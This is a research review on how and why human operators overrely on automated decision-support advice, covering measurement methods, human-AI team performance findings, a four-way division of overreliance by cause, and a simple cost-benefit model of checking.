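# Forms of overreliance on automated decision-support advice, and how they arise

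## What counts as relying too much on automated advice?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person (the operator) a recommendation, prediction or alert about a case but leaves the formal decision to them. Doctors use such systems to read scans, judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, lenders to screen loan applications and pilots to diagnose faults in flight. Overreliance means that the operator relies on the advice more than its quality in the case at hand warrants.

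A doctor in an emergency department, for example, must decide whether a patient has pneumonia. The doctor examines the patient and looks at a chest X-ray. An image-reading program marks a patch on the X-ray and reports that pneumonia is likely. The doctor may prescribe antibiotics, order another test or set the advice aside, which researchers call an override. The program uses only this X-ray, but the doctor can also open the patient's file, where an X-ray from two years ago shows that the patch is an old scar.

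### Terms

Reliance means acting on a system's advice, which is a behaviour an observer can record, whereas trust is an attitude. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but still bases sentences on its scores because the judge has no alternative or wants to hand off responsibility. Time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do with advice, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot establish that people rely too much on advice.

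Underreliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Older research on automation calls overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its summary of that research.

None of these terms explains why someone relies too much on automated advice. A doctor who accepts a false pneumonia reading may have skipped checking it, lacked the time to check, worked under a rule against overriding the system, or wanted the diagnosis to be true.

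Automation bias is an operator's tendency to follow automated cues instead of seeking information carefully, or despite contrary evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis with advisers from over 30 countries, find evidence of it in aviation, monitoring work and medical diagnosis with AI. They highlight a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. These are rather different causes, and the term "automation bias" covers both. Bengio and colleagues add that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and the operator's accountability. Little research has followed the same users over long periods.

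Complacency occurs when an operator checks an automated system less often, typically after it has been reliable for some time. It differs from automation bias, which concerns what the operator does with a cue.

Overreliance can lead to two kinds of error. A doctor makes a commission error by treating a patient for pneumonia that a program wrongly reported. The doctor makes an omission error by missing a collapsed lung because the program, which looks only for pneumonia, raised no alert. An explicit all-clear, such as a pathology program's report that a slide shows no tumour, falls between the two, and the counts below treat it as advice that the operator can accept or override.

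### Counting accepted and rejected advice

Experimenters usually give participants a series of cases with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes wrong. Each decision then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the participant followed it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | appropriate reliance | underreliance |
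| **Advice is wrong** | overreliance | appropriate override |

A study needs to measure the rows separately, because the overall acceptance rate is almost useless for judging the quality of the decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with ten yes-or-no decisions and an aid that is right in seven of them. An operator who accepts the seven right recommendations and overrides the other three gets all ten decisions right. Another operator also accepts seven recommendations, but accepts all three wrong ones and overrides three right ones, and so gets only four decisions right.

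In the table, "accepts" means only that the final decision matches the advice. If the doctor would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway, the match doesn't show that the program had any influence. Many experimenters therefore borrow a design from research on human advisers, in which participants record a first judgement, see the advice and then give a final answer. This shows whether they changed their minds. Under this stricter definition, as Eckhardt and colleagues explain, overreliance is switching from a right first judgement to a wrong final one after wrong advice. Underreliance is keeping a wrong first judgement after right advice.

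For estimates on a scale, researchers compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who first puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, sees an automated estimate of 80% and settles on 70% has moved 30 of the 40 percentage points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that the doctor adopted it outright.

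*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own first judgement. The level is undefined when the two agree.

Asking people for a judgement before showing them the advice has drawbacks as a way to measure reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Committing to an answer first is also a known remedy for overreliance, so the procedure may reduce the overreliance it is meant to measure. This matters for how far the experimental results generalize. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, of which twenty used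 this two-step design and twenty drew on novices. Raees and Papangelis also found that the field had not settled on common measures.

Clinical work fits the four cells even less well. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) observe in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinicians follow parts of a recommendation or let it prompt a further test. A doctor who reads the false pneumonia report and orders a CT scan has neither accepted nor rejected the report, and the scan may reveal what is really wrong.

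### Judging by outcome and by process

The four cells classify each decision by whether the advice proved right. Suppose the patient has a fever and a cough, no earlier X-ray exists, and the program reports pneumonia. The doctor agrees, but the patient turns out to have something else. This counts as overreliance, even though a careful colleague would have made the same decision. Now suppose the old X-ray is in the file and the doctor has time to open it but does not. This also counts as overreliance, but the complaint against the doctor is much stronger because the doctor could have found a reason to doubt the advice.

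*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, where accepting advice is appropriate if the advice is correct, from strategy-graded reliance, where it is appropriate if one would expect the AI to do better than the human. The paper argues for the strategy-graded standard because the outcome-graded standard can't be applied until the result is known and can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. For example, two loan applicants have identical files, the aid predicts that both will repay, and one defaults. Under the outcome-graded standard, accepting the advice was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, though no lender could have told them apart.

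Grading reliance by outcome can also overrate the operator. Someone who accepts every recommendation unread scores as appropriately reliant whenever the advice is right. Even someone with a perfect score can make poor decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* gives a hypothetical example of two people, one 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, who use an aid that is right only 10% of the time. Both always recognise its correct answers and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Their reliance is near perfect when graded by outcome, but their final accuracy is 82% and 55%.

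The process standard leaves open the hard question of what information the expectation should rest on. It could rest on the aid's past record alone, or also on features of the case, as when an experienced photographer overrides automatic exposure in a snowy landscape because cameras misjudge snow. The pneumonia program's record may favour accepting its advice even though the old X-ray is a reason not to. How much the doctor should have looked up depends on the time and effort it would have taken, and reasonable people can disagree about this.

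Complacency raises the same difficulty. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. A pilot who checks a gauge at sensible intervals will still miss some faults that arise between checks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a process standard for this case by working out the best pattern of checks for a flight simulation with one automated task and comparing participants' monitoring with that pattern.

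Outcomes are far easier to score, since the experimenter needs to know only the right answer. The rate at which people accept wrong advice measures how often the advice misled them, but judging whether they should have known better requires further evidence.

### A thousand cases

An example shows how far the two standards can differ. If an aid is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an operator working alone is right in 75%, the operator makes 100 errors by always following the aid and 250 by always deciding alone.

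If the operator follows the advice selectively and catches half of the wrong recommendations, 50 errors remain, and each right recommendation the operator overrides adds one more. The total stays below 100 only if the operator overrides fewer than 50 (about 5.6%) of the 900 right recommendations.

| Policy | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
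| Catch half, override 2% of right advice | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Catch half, override 10% of right advice | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Decide alone | – | – | 250 |

If an aid is right 90% of the time, its right recommendations outnumber its wrong ones nine to one, so overriding it improves accuracy only if the operator is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the aid is right 99% of the time, the operator must be more than 99 times as likely.

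The operator's own opinion is a weak guide to when the aid is wrong. If the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, the two disagree in 300 of the 1,000 cases, and the aid is right in 225 of them. An operator with no other information should therefore follow the aid whenever they disagree. The operator will then abandon a correct first judgement in 75 cases, and a researcher who counts switches will record all 75 as overreliance.

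Accepting some wrong advice can therefore be part of a sound policy, but that does not mean the operator can stop checking. The aid's 90% accuracy is an average, and it may do much worse on patients with old scars. If a doctor can spare the minute it takes to open the file, and doing so would expose most of those errors while casting doubt on few correct readings, the doctor should open it. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. Where a missed pneumonia does far more harm than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, the doctor has reason to check all-clears more carefully than alarms.

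Guo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a method for reanalysing experiments. They compare participants' performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. One experiment they reanalysed, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original team had suspected, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall. Much more of it came from failing to tell which questions the AI was likely to get right, so advice to trust the AI less would have helped them little.

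### People, machines and the two together

The widely cited paper *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone in the given experiment. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people working alone, by 0.64 on the same measure. The operator in the table who catches half of the wrong advice and overrides 10% of the right advice fits this pattern, with 140 errors against 250 for the human alone and 100 for the aid alone.

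When the AI is more accurate than people, a combined score below the AI's own means that people overrode right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice, so the negative figure is not in itself evidence of overreliance. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. They would have matched the AI's own score of 73% if they had accepted all its advice.

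Guo and colleagues point to an apparent contradiction in this literature. Teams of people and AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, yet researchers who count case by case trace most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice. Both findings can be true. In the thousand cases, an operator who catches only 10 of the 100 wrong recommendations and overrides 20 right ones makes 110 errors. Ninety of those come from accepting wrong advice, but following every recommendation would have produced only 100 errors.

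The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, but beat both by 0.46 when people were better. In a bird-identification task with the same design as the hotel-review task, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which is consistent with what Guo's team found about discrimination. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average doesn't reliably predict what will happen in any one workplace.

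The pattern largely holds in later work on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search the literature and extract the data. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 effect sizes for which the experimenters had also tested the AI alone.

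People working with AI sometimes do outperform the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, which copying its answers would not explain. Pooling separate judgements works too. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors differ and cancel out. People evidently know things that AI systems miss, but it is hard to get a single operator to use that knowledge in the right cases.

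One reason may be that most experiments give operators no chance to learn which cases those are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants in any condition what the right answers had been. In studies where the AI explained its advice, human–AI teams scored 0.31 below the better party without such feedback and 0.30 above it with feedback, though the interval around that gain includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other feature of the studies that offered it could explain the difference.

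## Into which forms can overreliance be divided?

Overreliance can be divided by cause into four forms: uncritical, time-pressured, forced and motivated. The cause matters because it determines what would have prevented the error. For example, a doctor might accept a program's false report of pneumonia without opening the old X-ray in the patient's file. Telling doctors that the program mistakes scars for pneumonia may help one who never thought to check, but not one who had no time to check or whose hospital forbids overriding the program.

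The four labels group findings that researchers have published under other names, often without separating causes, and are not an established taxonomy. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI outputs. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an umbrella term and sorts cases by whether the advice was better or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone, not by what caused the reliance.

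### Four questions about one diagnosis

Reliance is uncritical when the doctor has the time, the means and the freedom to scrutinise the advice but does not. Suppose the shift is quiet, the file is one click away and the hospital lets doctors overrule the program. The doctor reads the report, agrees with it and prescribes antibiotics without checking the file. Perhaps months of correct reports have made checking seem pointless, or the doctor never thought of it.

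Reliance is time-pressured when the doctor accepts the report because there is too little time to open the file. On a crowded night, for example, ten patients may be waiting, and the minute it takes to open the file would come out of someone else's care. Attention can also be limited, for instance when the doctor reads the report between two interruptions.

Reliance is forced if the doctor was not able or not free to depart from the advice. The old X-ray may be at another hospital, leaving the doctor with nothing at hand that could reveal the mistake. Hospital protocol may require treatment after every positive reading, or each override may count against the doctor at the next performance review. Sometimes the doctor is formally free to override the advice but cannot do so in practice. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this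 having "pseudo-options", giving as examples a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default.

Finally, motivated reliance occurs when the doctor gains something from accepting the report. A doctor who suspected pneumonia from the start may welcome the agreement and look no further. Another may accept the report expecting the program to be blamed if the diagnosis is wrong.

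Forced and motivated reliance are hard to tell apart, since a penalty for overriding and a reward for accepting both push the doctor towards accepting the program's advice. One test is what happens to a doctor who overrides the program and proves to be right. If the hospital still penalises the doctor, the reliance was forced. Otherwise, the doctor was free to override and had some other reason to prefer the program's answer.

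Forced reliance also changes how people see their own part in a bad outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The paper connects this with the usual conditions for moral responsibility, that a person's actions led to the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. It makes little sense to blame or retrain a doctor who could not have departed from the advice.

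### Older ways of dividing it

The best-known division comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means overreliance, and it covers all four of the doctors above. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, which can promote misuse. If a hospital installs the pneumonia program and then halves the time allowed for each patient, that is abuse, and when its doctors hurriedly accept the program's advice, that is misuse. The two terms are useful for showing that part of the cause lies outside the operator, but they don't distinguish the hurried doctor from the careless one.

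*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, came closer to a division by cause. It took up three explanations that the psychologists Mosier and Skitka had proposed: people save mental effort by adopting the machine's answer, they regard the machine as an authority, and they feel less responsible when they share a task with it. The report classes these as cognitive, social and motivational processes, respectively. The cognitive and social processes mostly describe uncritical reliance. The motivational group is broader than motivated reliance because it also includes workload and fatigue, which make effort more taxing. The overworked doctor and the doctor who hopes to shift blame therefore fall into the same group, although extra staff would help only the overworked one.

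Dzindolet and colleagues also show why misuse and disuse cannot serve as explanations. In their experiments, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, each shown for about three-quarters of a second. When students saw an automated detector's result before answering, they erred in 27% of the cases where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, so misuse was the more common problem. In other experiments, students answered before seeing the detector's result, and at the end chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those told that the detector had performed far better, 81% chose their own answers. The two measures differ too much to compare directly, but a similar aid led to both misuse and disuse, depending on the procedure.

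Forced reliance has no clear place in this line of work. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) covers only choices in which people can work without the automation.

These distinctions appear in research on human oversight, which examines what a person needs in order to stop an AI system from doing harm. Sterz and colleagues name four conditions. The person must be able to make a difference, know enough about the situation, be able to decide on an action and carry it through, and want to reduce the risk. The first condition is often unmet in forced reliance, and the last in motivated reliance. The knowledge condition can be unmet in different forms, since a doctor may not know about the scar because they did not look, lacked time or lacked access. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the overseer's authority, skill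 and willingness from the time and effort that an intervention takes. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection briefing, likewise treats operators' ability to do the task and their "fitting intentions" as separate assumptions, and recommends that organisations give them enough time for review. These works apply the distinctions to oversight in general, not to accepted advice in particular.

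### When does checking pay?

A simple model shows how the four forms differ. Checking advice benefits an operator only if the advice is wrong, the check reveals the mistake and the mistake would have cost the operator something. Checking therefore pays when

q × g × L > c

where q is the chance, as the operator believes it to be, that the advice is wrong; g is the chance that a check reveals a mistake if there is one; L is the loss that the operator would suffer from the error; and c is the cost of checking.

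Suppose the doctor correctly believes that the program misreads 5% of such X-rays and that opening the file would expose 60% of the misreadings. The doctor would lose 100 units from an undetected error and 1 unit from opening the file. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units, which is more than the 1 unit lost, so the doctor should open the file. Each form of overreliance changes this result in a different way.

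| Situation | What changes | Expected benefit of checking | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | – | 3 | 1 |
| Uncritical | doctor believes q is 0.01 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Time-pressured | c rises to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Forced: no means of checking | g falls to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forced: penalty of 90 for overriding | gain from catching an error falls to 10 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Motivated: blame falls elsewhere | L falls to 20 | 0.6 | 1 |

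The penalty reduces the gain from overriding the program. A doctor who finds the scar and overrides the program avoids a loss of 100 but incurs a penalty of 90, for a net gain of 10. If the penalty were above 100, even a doctor who knew the report was wrong would do better to accept it, so reminders to check would make no difference.

Only the uncritical doctor has misjudged anything, believing that the program misreads 1% of these X-rays when it misreads 5%. If the true figure were 1%, leaving the file closed would be sound practice. The other doctors have judged correctly, and the problem lies in the situation in which they work. For example, when blame falls elsewhere, an error harms the patient just as much but harms the doctor less. Training that corrects beliefs about a program's accuracy therefore suits uncritical reliance but is a weak remedy for the other three forms.

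A doctor can stop checking without holding an extreme belief. If the other values stay as in the starting case, checking is no longer worthwhile once the doctor thinks the program errs in fewer than one case in 60, or once the cost of checking passes 3. Smaller changes can also combine. Checking is still worthwhile if the doctor puts the error rate at 3%, which makes the benefit 1.8, or if the cost of checking doubles to 2. With both changes, the benefit of 1.8 is less than the cost of 2, and the doctor stops checking. Neither carelessness alone nor time pressure alone explains that decision, and many real decisions are probably mixed in this way.

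The model also leaves out the harm that checking can do. Suppose that opening the file leads the doctor to override one in 50 correct reports, with a loss of 100 each time. This reduces the benefit by 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9, leaving 1.1, barely more than the cost. A doctor who is easily misled by old X-rays may do just as well without checking them.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested an account close to this one in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh, perhaps subconsciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. In five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Without explanations, participants accepted more wrong suggestions as the mazes grew harder. Some participants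 saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, so that a wrong route visibly ran through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

These results support the parts of the model that concern the effort of checking and the loss from an error. They provide little evidence about beliefs, because the team deliberately held trust steady by giving participants no figure for the AI's accuracy and, after training, no feedback on their answers. Participants also faced no penalty for rejecting a suggestion. They were online workers solving puzzles for a few dollars, so the study doesn't show how strongly doctors would respond to the same pressures.

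The model does not account for some forms of overreliance. Beck and colleagues list three errors behind poor choices about automation: operators may fail to recognise that they have an alternative, misjudge what the alternatives are worth, or knowingly pick the worse one. The model handles misjudgement well, but it treats a doctor who never thinks of checking as if that doctor had considered checking and decided against it. It also assumes that an operator who finds good evidence against the advice will override it unless a penalty prevents this, whereas some operators see the evidence and defer even without a penalty.

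### Weak and strong automation bias

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) use this difference to divide automation bias into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, the operator follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the operator has attended to such evidence and follows the system anyway. The doctor who leaves the file closed shows the weak form. An example of the strong form is a doctor who opens the file, sees that the patch was there two years ago, and still prescribes antibiotics because the program reported pneumonia.

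Weak automation bias largely coincides with uncritical reliance. Strong automation bias fits the four forms less neatly. If the doctor had time and freedom and nothing to gain, it is closest to uncritical reliance, but the doctor did look at the evidence and gave it too little weight, so making the file easier to open would not help. Jovchevski and colleagues also judge the two morally different. They treat the weak kind as negligence, and the strong kind as a deference that interferes with the operator's autonomy and with the duty to exercise judgement.

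Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak kind with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. The students made more errors with wrong advice than with no advice, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. The example of the strong kind is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. Switching improved accuracy in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct assessment in the other 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, as strong automation bias.

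An anonymous reviewer of their paper doubted that these were cases of bias. The pathology study did not control for confidence. An expert who is unsure of an estimate and has found the AI reliable may be rational to defer to it. Excluding such cases would limit strong automation bias to people who are sure that the advice is wrong but follow it anyway, and it is unclear whether there are any.

Jovchevski and colleagues define overtrust as trusting a system more than its capabilities warrant. Low confidence may cause a person to overtrust, but it does not affect whether the trust is warranted. They give the example of a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with this kind of income, but defers to it because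 it has generally been accurate. The deference looks biased because the officer, though unsure, has a specific reason to discount this rating.

They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants judged from a stranger's record whether that person would cooperate in a game. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

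The loan officer is a convincing case, and the game shows that people do act on AI advice against a fairly firm judgement of their own. The pathology figures are weaker support. In all 67 cases, the expert formed a view and then switched to the AI's conflicting recommendation. Calling 38 of these switches biased and the other 29 not judges them by outcome. The near-even split suggests that switching did slightly more harm than good in that study, but it doesn't show which switches were unreasonable. That would depend on what reasons each expert had to doubt the AI on that image, as the loan officer had with the applicant.

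It is also unclear what happens in the mind of someone who defers this way. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman's observation that there is little evidence on whether people give automated information too much weight or look at the contrary evidence without really taking it in. If they don't take it in, the strong kind of overreliance would be less distinct from the weak kind.

### The dispute over scope

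Researchers disagree about which cases of overreliance count as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues define it narrowly. They consider contradictory evidence accessible only if a person with the expertise the role requires could recognise it without an unreasonable burden. By their definition, an operator with an unreasonable workload therefore does not show automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces used during the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts sometimes approved targets within seconds, which others have described as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, insofar as the analysts lacked the time to verify a target or act on what they found, the resulting killings were instead examples of "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system.

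They exclude institutional pressure for a similar reason. In a survey they cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of making a decision. Doctors who depart from NarxCare, a system that monitors prescribing, may face professional sanctions. The deference in both cases comes from these pressures rather than from too much trust in the machine.

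Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, guidance on clinical reasoning and decision-making, uses "automation bias" more loosely, to mean a tendency to accept AI recommendations uncritically, "potentially due to time pressure" or to clinicians' lack of confidence in the task. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that time constraints and workload affect the amount of automation bias, and disagree with the guidance only when the workload becomes unreasonable. They do not say where that point lies, which makes many shifts hard to classify.

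The narrow use of "automation bias" is easier to justify when blame is at issue, because calling an overloaded analyst biased draws attention away from whoever set the workload. The distinction matters less when counting misdiagnoses, because the patient receives the wrong treatment either way. It makes sense to use "automation bias" for the narrower tendency and "overreliance" for the wider class of behaviour.

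Some definitions would also narrow overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls it "typically unintentional" and traces it to misaligned trust or expectations. Read strictly, this would exclude the doctor who wants to shift the blame to the program and the judges who use a tool they don't believe in. *Show me the evidence* (2026), by contrast, allows that overreliance may stem from a wish to avoid responsibility for a decision.

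The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as a behaviour, and they acknowledge that people also rely on systems to save time, reduce workload and avoid risks. Their "typically" is a claim about frequency, which they offer as a common thread in definitions without counting motives. Intent can also concern either the reliance or its outcome. The doctor who hopes to shift blame means to rely on the program, but does not mean to misdiagnose the patient.

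Reliance under time pressure raises a different difficulty. Hunter and colleagues define people as over-reliant when they follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. With ten seconds to decide, the doctor might well do worse alone than the program does, so accepting its report would not be overreliance. With a minute and the patient's file, the doctor would do better than the program. Whether the hurried acceptance counts as overreliance therefore depends on whether the standard is what the doctor could do alone on that shift or on a reasonable one.

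## Why do operators accept advice they could have checked?

Operators often accept advice unchecked even when they have the time, means and freedom to check it. Checking takes effort, and the system may have been right so often that the effort seems wasted. Some operators believe that machines judge better than people, or doubt their own ability. Seeing the system's answer first can also influence how they interpret the evidence.

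These causes often act together, and researchers disagree about whether the main one is effort or too much trust. The remedy depends on the cause, since a doctor who finds the patient's file tedious to open needs a better interface, while one who overrates the program needs better information about it.

### Saving mental effort

The best-known demonstration is a flight simulation described in Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992). Jovchevski and colleagues report that an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. Some pilots would therefore have chosen the wrong engine anyway, and the automated checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. The figures don't show whether the pilots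 ignored the instruments or read them and followed the checklist anyway.

Mosier and Skitka favour the first explanation. In their account, people generally spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can, so they use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, add that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to process all the information they have. The account covers both a doctor who never opens the file and one who only skims it.

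*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a more controlled test. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

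Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for unaided students, because the aid was usually right.

The unaided students had the same joystick task and noticed nearly all of the six unannounced events, so lack of time cannot explain why the aided students missed so many. The aided students had stopped watching the gauges as closely, although a glance would have been enough. It is unclear whether this saved them any effort, because they rated the task as just as difficult, reported trying just as hard, and tracked the target no better than the unaided students.

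In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had no significant effect on how many wrong instructions they followed. Students whose training described the tendency to over-rely on such aids followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this training did not reduce omission errors.

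### Trust learned from correct advice

An aid that is usually right gives its operator few chances to learn when it is wrong. If the pneumonia program misreads 5% of X-rays, the chance that a doctor's first 20 reports are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A doctor who judges by those 20 reports may conclude that the program hardly ever errs and stop opening files. The doctor then takes wrong reports for correct ones, because he or she doesn't see the old X-rays that would reveal the errors, and can underestimate the error rate for a long time.

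Experiments support the first step of this process. In *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* (2024), participants played rock–paper–scissors with advice from an algorithm. They relied on the advice more after early successes and less after early errors, though overall they often used it too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility before introducing wrong ones.

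Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that a more accurate aid can increase automation bias by strengthening trust. Even so, fewer errors may get through with the more accurate aid. Suppose one aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its operator catches half of the errors, while another is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases and its operator catches only one. The second operator accepts 90% of the wrong advice instead of 50%, but 9 errors get through instead of 50. A study that reported only the percentage of wrong advice accepted would make the more accurate aid look worse.

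### Belief that machines judge better

Some people trust a machine before they have any experience of it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet's team in which most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin.

Such expectations can make people less accurate than they would be alone. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an economics experiment, participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI lie detector. When the detector was poor and participants didn't know it, they did worse than they could have alone. They recovered once the experimenters disclosed how accurate it was. A good detector improved their accuracy with or without disclosure.

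In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, many players followed AI-labelled advice to cooperate with a stranger they distrusted. Players received advice in only one round, so they had no chance to learn from experience to trust it. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), a conference paper the same team wrote before the results, explains the design. One player chooses between keeping a sum of money and handing all of it to a stranger. The experimenters triple whatever the stranger receives, and the stranger either keeps everything or returns half. In each round, players meet a new stranger and see that stranger's record.

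Under these rules, a player who hands over one unit gets back 1.5 units if the stranger cooperates and nothing otherwise, so handing it over is worthwhile on average only if the chance of cooperation is above two-thirds. If a player puts that chance at 10% before seeing the advice, then by Bayes' rule the advice can justify handing over the money only if the player thinks the AI is at least 18 times as likely to recommend cooperating with a trustworthy stranger as with an untrustworthy one. Nothing seems to justify that belief about an untested adviser.

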